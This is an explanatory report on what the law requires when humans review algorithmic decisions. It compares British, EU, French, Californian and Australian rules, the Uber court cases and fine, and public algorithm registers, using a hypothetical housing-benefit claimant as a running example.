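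The training criterion is a poor fit for DWP's checks on Universal Credit advances. Staff who do not know that a model produced a referral can hardly understand the model's logic and limitations, but not knowing also keeps them from deferring to it. Their review should not count as less meaningful than that of a well-trained colleague who sees the score and follows it. The criterion makes more sense for reviewers who use the model's output.

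On documentation, the ICO says only that organisations "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". It does not list what to write down. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of ways to prevent discrimination by AI, recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the system triggered a special intervention such as a warning, and whether and why the human agreed. The study points out that when a system passes only its uncertain predictions to a person, people may merely rubber-stamp the confident ones. Logging agreements as well as overrides would reveal this.

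The wording may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to *Automated decision-making*, a law firm's briefing (Leiu, 2026). The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the firm expected later in the year.

### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its tool for people who design a review process and those who carry it out. It stresses that the tool is not a checklist and that some questions will not fit every process. It published a consultation draft in March 2025 and planned to release a revised version later that year.

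The regulator's questions about people start with whether the reviewer has more information than the algorithm or, if not, can get it. It also asks whether reviewers may disregard, correct or add to the algorithm's data, on what basis they should go against the result, and whether they know what the organisation expects of them. The regulator warns that the decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter.

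The Dutch regulator gives examples of what a human reviewer might notice. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. An algorithm might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late when the worker had a dentist's appointment. In a similar example, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when an HR manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. A manager who looked only at that data would not learn about the appointment. The Dutch questions are therefore a better test of a review's substance than the British example.

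On technology and design, the tool covers automation bias and its opposite, aversion to algorithms. It also covers the interface, the effect of routine, and the amount, context and order of the data on the screen. The order could have mattered to Mrs Daly, because a caseworker who read the letter before seeing the mismatch in her income would have known what the £600 was. On process, the tool covers timing, workload, authority and support. A final chapter on governance includes training, testing and monitoring.

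More information is not always better. The regulator notes that requesting further documents can burden the affected person, and that reviewers bring their own biases. It gives the example of an insurance intermediary who tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Those instructions would compromise the reviewers' judgement even if they had plenty of time and every document.

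### Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam courts

Four drivers challenged Uber in court after it permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud, in the fullest European test of a claimed human review. Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud, a risk team then investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found meaningful human involvement, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

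The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that its software applied dozens of rules, and that internal protocols required the two employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. As described, this process would satisfy much of the regulators' test.

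The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the judges as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

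The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which the court thought made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is good evidence that a person took part, but it doesn't prove that the driver's answers could have changed anything. A careful reviewer might also reach a sound decision from documents alone, but would need notes to prove it. If Mrs Daly's council had telephoned her, it would have had evidence of a real review, and she could have explained the £600.

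Uber maintained that people had made the decisions, and said that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers in very specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020. The court had ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, and in October 2023 the District Court found that it had failed to do so for two drivers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union, says that Uber had supplied further information only about the human review. The judge held that this information contained nothing about the automated part. By then the penalties, at €4,000 a day, had reached €584,000.

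### The fine of €824,990,000

The Dutch regulator's case against Uber was simpler because the regulator found no human involvement. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers, which a human-rights organisation took to the French regulator. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them.

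Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip they did not mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The effect was significant because blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

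Uber disputes important parts of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out temporary blocks for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people lost income. Uber's point about the length of the blocks is stronger, since an hour without work may not be a significant effect, though a month clearly is.

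Uber also said that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The company added that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal. If the reviews now happen before Uber blocks an account, they may well satisfy Article 22, but they don't change how Uber made the earlier decisions.

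Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%. Close to 40% of the total value of GDPR fines announced by May 2026 was under challenge or annulled, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

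Even if the fine is upheld, organisations will learn little from it about how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found none. The 2023 ruling is more useful to an organisation with reviewers. It is also relevant to Uber's defence. Uber says it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review, but the appeal court had found its evidence of such review insufficient for three drivers.

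Some automated decisions are too numerous for anyone to review one by one. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a Dutch class action against Uber, the claimants argue that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting each driver's pay and allocating each ride. If they win, Uber could hardly comply by having a person review every fare. It would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

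The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let an organisation automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

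### California's definition and its duty to corroborate

California's privacy regulations count a human as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. From January 2027, a business that uses the technology without such a reviewer to make significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing or employment must follow the rules on automated decision-making. The regulations do not cover public bodies, so they would not apply to a Californian counterpart of Mrs Daly's council.

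This definition is close to the ICO's but requires less technical understanding. A reviewer may know that a score of 83 means "check this claim" without knowing what tends to raise scores. The caseworker would have caught the mistake in Mrs Daly's case if they had followed the part about other relevant information.

California has gone further for workers facing discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog article that draws on law firms' summaries, explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work or witness interviews. An employer may not use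 an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

SB 947 requires the reviewer to find something that supports the output, whereas the other tests let a reviewer accept it after finding nothing wrong. An employer under SB 947 therefore can't treat a blank record as the reviewer's agreement.

Evidence corroborates a score only to the extent that it is independent of that score. If software scores a warehouse worker as slow and a manager copies the score into the worker's evaluation, a reviewer could then "confirm" the score with the evaluation. A witness or a sample of the work would be a better check. Enforcement may also be weak, since the Act caps penalties at $500 per violation and workers cannot sue under it.

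### The duty to inquire into advice

British public bodies have a further duty, whether or not a decision is solely automated. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords held that a public decision maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Someone challenging a decision can argue that an AI system's output is a form of advice, and that an official must find out what it is based on and how far it can be trusted before adopting it.

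The argument also applies to decision support, which Article 22A does not cover when the human involvement is meaningful. An official may have full authority, read the output carefully and sincerely agree with it, but never ask whether the tool was tested on similar cases. That official could meet most of the ICO's criteria and still fail to make a reasonable inquiry.

A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling gives the argument some support. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, and an officer checked each match before anyone approached the person. The court found that the force had still breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the officer's check did not make up for this. The case concerned a different duty, so it does not prove that *Tameside* applies to AI advice in the same way.

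Courts also generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and officials routinely rely on expert advice without redoing the work. The council can be expected to test a statistical model, even though a caseworker can't. It could then give caseworkers the results in a usable form, such as a warning that one-off payments often produce false mismatches. A record that it had tested the tool and told staff about the weaknesses would be its best answer to a claim that nobody inquired.

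### Disagreeing with a system that outperforms people

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek object that people have little meaningful to add to a system that outperforms them, and this objection can be raised against all of these tests. A numerical example shows when it holds.

A caseworker who is less accurate than the software overall can still reduce errors by overriding it on the kinds of claim the caseworker judges better. Suppose the council's software proposes the right award for 950 of 1,000 claims, and a caseworker working alone would get 900 right. Twenty of the claims include a one-off payment. The software gets 12 of those wrong, but the caseworker, who reads the letters, gets only two wrong. If the caseworker overrides the software only on those 20 claims, total errors fall from 50 to 40.

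This works only if the caseworker knows when to disagree. A caseworker who replaced the software's answer with their own on every claim would raise the number of errors from 50 to 100. The advantage may also be temporary. Once the council notices the pattern, it can add a separate field for one-off payments, and the software will stop making most of those mistakes. Each such improvement leaves the reviewer with less to add, so the objection gets stronger as systems get better.

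Some disagreements are about what to do, even when the prediction is accurate. A council has some choice about whether to recover an overpayment from a pensioner who did nothing wrong, and even a program that predicts overpayments perfectly can't determine how lenient the council should be. The Dutch regulator calls this human contribution discretion and admits that it is hard to defend. In its example, software rates a candidate 9, but an interviewer doubts the candidate's leadership. The interviewer then begins to doubt their own judgement because the number seems more solid than an impression.

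But the law does not require reviewers to disagree. A caseworker who reads the file, finds the proposed award right and approves it has been meaningfully involved, provided that the caseworker would have decided differently if the file had contained a different letter. A council can test this with the planted errors described earlier, whatever the software's average accuracy.

The objection is hardest to answer when the reviewer has the same data as the program, no contact with the affected person and no discretion over the outcome. An organisation in that position would do better to call the decision automated and provide the safeguards. Since February 2026, British law has made this easier for most decisions, but strict limits remain on those that use sensitive information such as health data. A council that assessed disability-related claims this way would need a legal basis for automating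 them, even if a caseworker had to click "accept".

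## What does the law require people to be told about the human part?

Under British and Californian privacy law and the GDPR, special duties to explain an algorithm apply only if no person took a real part in the decision. French law, the EU's AI Act and a new Australian rule also cover algorithms that help a person decide. All of these laws focus more on explaining the algorithm than on describing the reviewer. French law comes closest to requiring an account of the human part, because public bodies must say on request how much an algorithm contributed to a decision. However, researchers who tried to use such rights got almost nothing.

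The duties can apply at three points. A notice before use tells people that an organisation runs a system that may affect them. Information with the decision reaches them while they can still challenge the result. An explanation on request reaches only people who suspect there is something to ask about. Suppose the letter cutting Mrs Daly's housing benefit gives the new award and the caseworker's name but leaves out her risk score. She would have no reason to ask about the score or to explain the £600 payment that raised it.

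### France: how much did the algorithm contribute?

French law combines information with the decision and an explanation on request. Since parliament passed a digital law in 2016, Article L. 311-3-1 of the administrative code has required any individual decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing to carry an explicit statement to that effect. The person can then ask how the processing worked. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists four items that the public body must supply in an intelligible form:

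- the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations the program carried out

Only the first item concerns the human part, and only indirectly. If Mrs Daly lived in France, her council might answer that a score had selected her claim for review and that a caseworker had then worked out the award. She would not learn from this that the caseworker had left the pension scheme's letter unopened. The second item might help her more, because a list of the data would show her monthly income as £600 and she could correct it. The public body may withhold anything that would reveal a secret protected by law.

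The best evidence on compliance comes from Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*. In 2023 their team at a university near Paris requested information about 14 algorithms, ranging from one in a metro turnstile to a model of tax-fraud risk. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. In the sixth, Pôle Emploi, the public employment agency, released the source code of a program for prioritising jobseekers' emails. The test was small, included private organisations and relied on three different legal rights, so it doesn't give a compliance rate for the four items. But the requesters were lawyers and computer scientists who knew which legal provisions to cite, so an ordinary claimant would probably do no better.

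Ducros and colleagues also collected 163 court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone relied on Article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, and most of the claimants were fighting demands to repay money. They suspected that a risk score had picked them out for a check, as it did Mrs Daly, and argued that the demand was unlawful because it did not mention an algorithm. The courts rejected this argument in every case except one. In December 2022, the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise held that a demand to repay housing aid was unlawful because it lacked the required statement.

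The other courts usually reasoned that the score had only been used to choose whom to check. A sworn officer had then examined the file and reached a conclusion, so the decision rested on human judgement and the duty did not apply. Ducros and colleagues object that this splits a single process, since without the score there would have been no check and therefore no demand. That argument is too broad on its own, because a neighbour's tip-off can also start a check, and few people would say that the resulting decision was based on the tip-off. The history of the rule supports the claimants better. The Senate added the compulsory statement in 2016, against the government's wishes, because a right to an explanation would be useless to people who did not know that an algorithm had been used. This also applies to people selected for a check by a score, who do not know about the algorithm unless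 they are told.

The judges also disagreed about how large a part the algorithm must play for the article to apply. Eight rulings rejected the argument because the decision did not rest *solely* on an algorithm, a condition that the article does not contain. Five others, including one from France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that the article applies when an algorithm forms the basis of a decision "in whole or in part". *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Forteza's written parliamentary question about the family benefits fund, also describes the statement as compulsory whenever an algorithm has contributed to a decision. In five cases the court faulted the claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, although the missing statement should have told them.

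Parliament added to the confusion in 2018 by attaching an explicit penalty only to fully automated decisions. These have been void without the statement since 1 July 2020, according to Etalab's *Webinaire algorithmes* (2020), training slides from the government's open-data office. The law specifies no penalty for omitting the statement from decisions with a human reviewer, and 37 of the rulings treated it as a formality whose absence would not make a decision unlawful.

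These rulings come from a narrow set of cases. A single lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimants in 90% of them, and hardly anyone who lost took the case to the Conseil d'État. Nearly all the claimants cited the missing statement as one of several arguments for cancelling a debt, and did not ask the court to order an explanation. Judges have therefore hardly ever considered the right to learn the algorithm's "degree and manner" of contribution.

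### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR requires a notice at the start and an explanation on request. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation must disclose automated decision-making whether it collected the data from the person or obtained it elsewhere. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 15 entitles the person to ask for the same information later. None of the three articles mentions a human reviewer. The duties apply to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. Because the wording is "at least in those cases", an organisation may also explain systems that only support human decisions, but it does not have to.

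Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it did. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

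An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the agency's account was accurate.

The EU judges instead ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms that would let her challenge the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and CK had to be able to understand which of her data it had used. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is called a counterfactual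 explanation.

Such a statement could have helped Mrs Daly if she had lived in the EU and a program had cut her award without human involvement. The council could have told her that the program would have left her award at £104 if the income field had contained £160 instead of £600. She would have seen the mistake at once, but she might not have found it by studying a formula.

The court held that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled that EU law precludes a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The regulator or court must weigh the interests case by case, and the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

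This protects the affected person from having the company alone decide what is secret, but it can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to have the decision enforced.

The ruling does little to make organisations disclose human involvement, because it concerns the use of personal data "by automated means". An organisation could explain its program perfectly and leave out the employee who chose the threshold. The Uber litigation had produced the opposite problem, an account of the human review with no explanation of the automated part.

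People can get some information even when a reviewer took part. The court distinguished the right to an explanation from the ordinary right to see one's personal data and check that they are correct. The ordinary right applies however the organisation reached its decision. Mrs Daly could use the British version of it to ask for her file and might find the £600 entry. She is less certain to see her score, because Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets authorities that administer housing benefit withhold a fraud-risk classification if disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively. Her score covers innocent errors as well as fraud, so the council might not be able to rely on that exemption.

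### The AI Act's right to hear what role the AI played

The AI Act goes further than the GDPR because it covers systems that merely assist a human decision maker. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are listed in an annex and include many used in recruitment, lending and public benefits. *Article 26*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires organisations to inform people when they use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The article sets no deadline for telling anyone else.

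The notice can be very short. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. The recital does not suggest describing the reviewer. Recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation but create no duty of their own.

*Article 86* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to an explanation of a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can require the organisation to explain clearly the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling found a right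 to an explanation of solely automated decisions in the GDPR, so Article 86 will probably matter most for systems that support human decisions.

An honest account of the AI's role should also reveal something about the human's. If a program proposed an award and a caseworker could only accept it or refer it upwards, that arrangement is part of the procedure. But a council could also write that the system "supported" an officer who "made the final decision", and not tell the claimant whether the officer had read the file. The French wording is better here because it covers the *degree* of the algorithm's contribution as well as its role.

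The phrase "on the basis of the output" may also lead to the French dispute arising elsewhere in the EU. An authority could say that its score selected the claim but that the decision was based on a caseworker's findings. The notice duty in Article 26 may be harder to avoid this way, since a program that selects which files caseworkers open arguably assists in making decisions about the people in those files.

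Few people can rely on these rights yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Article 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in the annex. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for the right to an explanation.

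Article 86 therefore appears to be in force already, but lawmakers postponed the part containing the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. An authority could answer a request today by arguing that no system in the annex legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which already lists the system. The authority's argument seems stronger, because the article covers only systems that are both listed and high-risk.

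Older systems have even longer to comply. If an organisation puts a system into service before December 2027, the Act will apply only once someone significantly changes its design. A bank's unchanged program therefore has no final deadline, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A claimant whose council keeps an old scoring program unchanged could wait until then for a right to an explanation.

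### Britain, California and Australia

Britain has duties at all three points, but they apply only when no person reviews the decision. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers privacy notices, access requests and the Article 22C safeguards separately. Under those safeguards, which have applied in their present form since February 2026, an organisation that takes a significant, solely automated decision must give the person information about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result (ICO, *What are the ADM safeguards?*).

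According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?*, the organisation has to offer the information without waiting for a request and should avoid overly technical accounts of how the code works. The information also has to be about the actual decision. Leiu notes that repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough, because people need to know which factors influenced their own result before they can choose whether to contest it. If the final guidance keeps these provisions, British claimants in automated cases will receive, without asking, much of the information CK spent years trying to obtain.

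Mrs Daly would receive none of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* applies Article 22C only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, and her caseworker's review probably counts as meaningful even though it was done badly. If a program had cut her award on its own, the council would have had to tell her what had influenced the result and invite her reply. Because a person made the decision, after misreading her bank statement, the council can leave out the score. Other law may entitle her to reasons for the cut, but a letter could give those reasons in full ("your pension income is £600 a month") without mentioning what led the council to look at her claim.

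*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act that Parliament has since rewritten, sets out parallel safeguards for police forces and other law-enforcement bodies. These too apply only to solely automated decisions. While the new rules were still a bill, the legal charity Public Law Project warned in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that Article 22C risked being a missed opportunity to improve and clarify the existing safeguards. It also objected that the bill would let computers make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement.

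Under California's rules, from January 2027 a business that uses automated technology to make a significant decision must first tell people why it uses the technology, how it works and what rights they have, including any right to opt out. People can later ask for an explanation of the system's logic and the outcome in their own case. The business doesn't have to provide the notice or the explanation if a reviewer's role in the decision meets California's definition of human involvement.

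Australia has chosen a lighter but broader duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must include certain information in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a computer program to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The regulator, the OAIC, summarised the duty in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use. It must also list, separately, the kinds of decision a program makes alone and the kinds where a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision.

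Readers can learn from that separation whether a person is involved, but not what the reviewer sees or how often the reviewer disagrees. The duty also requires only general information, so an Australian in Mrs Daly's position could read the whole policy without learning that a program had flagged her claim. An agency might even leave such programs out, arguing that choosing which claims to review is not directly related to deciding them.

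### When a token reviewer removes the right to know

The table compares the duties that each law attaches specifically to algorithmic decisions.

| Law | Notice before use | Information with the decision | Explanation on request | Covers decision support? | Must it describe the human's role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French administrative code | None to the individual | Statement that an algorithm was used | Four items | Yes on its wording, but courts often exclude risk scores that only select cases | Indirectly, through the algorithm's degree and manner of contribution |
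| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Yes | No separate duty | Logic, significance and envisaged consequences | No | No express duty |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Yes for workers; no fixed time for others | No separate duty | AI system's role and main elements of the decision | Yes, for high-risk systems | Indirectly, through the AI system's role |
| UK GDPR, including Article 22C | Yes, in the privacy notice | Yes, specific to the decision | Yes | No | No express duty, but people can obtain human intervention |
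| California | Yes | No separate duty | Logic and outcome | No, if the reviewer meets the legal definition | Not if such a reviewer took part, because the duties then fall away |
| Australia | General description in the privacy policy | None | None under this duty | Yes | Only by separating decisions that a program makes alone from those it informs |

Where the fifth column is "no", an organisation can avoid its duties by adding a reviewer. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that, in practice, much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to escape Article 22. Adding a token reviewer makes no legal difference, but the organisation is the first to judge whether its review was meaningful. If it decides the review was meaningful, it sends an ordinary letter, and the affected person has no sign that there is anything to dispute.

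Suppose Mrs Daly's council let a program propose every award and gave caseworkers ten seconds to approve each one. The council would still owe her the safeguards in Article 22C, but to enforce them she would have to show that a review she had never seen was a sham. She would first have to find out that the program existed. The French claimants who had to prove that an algorithm was involved faced the same difficulty. The Uber drivers knew that an app managed their work and still spent years in court.

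Some organisations seem to get this judgement wrong. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement, and the ICO had already found employers treating rubber-stamped rejections as human decisions. Some of these employers may have believed in good faith that a manager's click was enough, but rejected applicants would have gone uninformed either way.

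A duty that applies regardless of human involvement would remove the incentive to add a nominal reviewer. The modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data-protection treaty, includes such a duty. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, it gives people a right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results an organisation applies to them, whether or not the decision was solely automated. This would help people whose reviewer was real but mistaken, as Mrs Daly's was. But a claimant who has never heard of the score is unlikely to request the reasoning behind it. France's compulsory statement deals with that problem if courts enforce it.

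### Would wider duties burden trivial uses?

The usual reply is that programs now take part in so many decisions that a wider duty would mostly produce paperwork about harmless ones. *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, by the British technology trade body techUK, says that most uses are low-risk, such as personalised services, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks. techUK was arguing for fewer limits on automation, but the point applies equally to a duty to inform.

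Two of the three examples are convincing. People don't need a letter explaining how a website recognised their phone, but they do need an explanation of a credit check like the one that lost CK a €10 phone contract. The laws can also exclude logins without a test for human involvement, because every law in the table except the French one already limits its main duties to decisions with significant effects or to high-risk uses. A rule that covered all *significant* decisions, with or without a reviewer, would not require an explanation from an organisation that automatically remembers a customer's preferred language.

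However, significance is hard to judge. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft treats it as depending on the person, so a decision that is minor for most people may be serious for a child or someone vulnerable. Unless an organisation can confidently identify such cases, the ICO expects it to apply the safeguards to all its decisions of that type. A wider duty would extend this caution to decision support, so a company might send notices to thousands of people who have no use for them.

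People may also stop reading a statement that appears on every letter, because it tells them very little. Almost every official letter depends on some program, if only to add up figures, and Forteza's question listed tax calculations among the decisions that need a statement in France. Excluding programs that only apply a fixed rule, as the ICO does, would reduce the number of notices, though such a program can still apply the right rule to the wrong data.

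The cost also depends on the type of duty. Once an organisation has written a standard sentence saying that a program selected a claim for review, adding it to each letter costs almost nothing. An individual explanation takes staff time, but only for the people who ask. French courts issued an average of only six rulings a month that mentioned Article L. 311-3-1. That figure leaves out requests that never reached a court, and it would probably rise if public bodies included the statement more reliably. Some of the extra requests would come from people like Mrs Daly, who could have cleared up the £600 in a phone call if she had known it was in question.

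## What do public algorithm registers record about human involvement?

An algorithm register is a public database in which organisations describe the algorithmic tools they use. People can consult one without knowing whether a program played any part in their case. The OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024) maps 83 such collections worldwide. Readers can often learn from an entry who makes the final decision and what that person sees, but rarely how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they change the result.

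### Six fields about people in the British standard

British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government first published in November 2021. Central government departments must now complete it for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the duty also covers arm's-length bodies that deliver public services. Councils don't have to complete it, so Mrs Daly's council could use its risk score without publishing anything.

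Each record has a short first tier for the general public and a longer second tier for readers such as journalists, academics and campaign groups. The UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) explains that this split came from a public engagement study. The six fields about people are all in the second tier. Someone who reads only the first tier should understand in general terms how the tool fits into the decision, but may not find out who checks it.

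The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for officials completing the template, includes a fictional record for a council program that allocates secondary school places. The table shows the record's answers next to the field definitions from the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021).

| Field | What officials should describe | The school-places answer |
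|---|---|---|
| Process integration | How the tool fits into the decision and how much it influences it | The tool recommends an allocation, and the admissions team reviews it before families hear the result |
| Provided information | What the decision maker sees, and any procedure for documenting how far the tool influenced decisions | A recommendation, the factors behind each child's place, and a map of applicants' homes |
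| Human decisions and review | What people decide, and when and how they check the output | The team "sense checks" the allocations, schools can review their own, and a director approves the result; officers can override the tool |
| Frequency and scale of usage | How often the organisation uses the tool, and for how many decisions | About 3,000 decisions a year |
| Required training | What users, maintainers and overseers must learn | How to use the tool and troubleshoot |
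| Appeals and review | How the public can challenge a decision | Families have two weeks to appeal to human officers, and will probably succeed only if the council misapplied its criteria |

A parent could learn a good deal from this. The check happens before the council announces the places, and officers can see why the tool chose each school and change the places. The answer about appeals is unusually frank about the chances of success.

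But "sense checks" could describe very different amounts of checking. The fictional council expects the tool to save five full-time employees four weeks' work, or about 15 minutes per child, assuming a 37-hour week. The record doesn't give the time left for checking. The council could use the same term whether one officer did all the checking in a week, which would allow about 44 seconds per child, or a whole team spent a month on it.

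The training answer has a similar gap, because an officer who can operate the tool may still not know when to distrust it. The example also omits any procedure for documenting how much the tool influenced decisions. Version 2.1 asked for this procedure under "provided information", if one existed. Of everything in the six fields, it would best help an outsider judge whether people follow the tool automatically.

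In the technical part of the example, under model performance, the council says it counts the decisions that a human overrides and the appeals that succeed. It gives neither number, although the override rate alone would have let readers check whether the team ever changed a decision.

The guidance suggests around 150 words for all six answers together, but the official example is about 350 words long.

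The UK government has changed which fields about human involvement are compulsory. An early version, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, required only the account of human decisions among these fields and set no status for training or provided information. Version 2.1 made the training and provided information fields compulsory but left appeals optional. Later guidance requires officials to complete the appeals field if the tool makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. Otherwise, they must write a sentence explaining why they left it out.

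The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced Version 4, the current template, in May 2025. This version has clearer prompts and a data section that separates the data used to develop a model from the data used to run it. The announcement mentions no new questions about reviewers.

British records also give the job title of the senior official responsible for the tool, but not their name. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that a Chinese company must give regulators the identity of the person responsible for an algorithm, with proof of employment, before it can launch a service. The public sees little beyond the algorithm's name, category, owner and purpose. Diakopoulos proposed publicly naming the people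 involved, but neither country does so.

### What a reader learns from real British records

DWP's record for its Universal Credit advances model describes what reviewers see and what DWP hides from them. Its only indication that many requests never reach a reviewer is the phrase "approved automatically".

The Independent reported that DWP's first entry in the register covered a different tool and appeared a year after the duty began. The tool matches medical information for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. DWP states that after the tool offers a match, an "agent performs a case review" to decide the claim. Computer Weekly reports that DWP acknowledges in its risk assessment that agents may simply accept the match, a form of automation bias that would make their decisions less meaningful.

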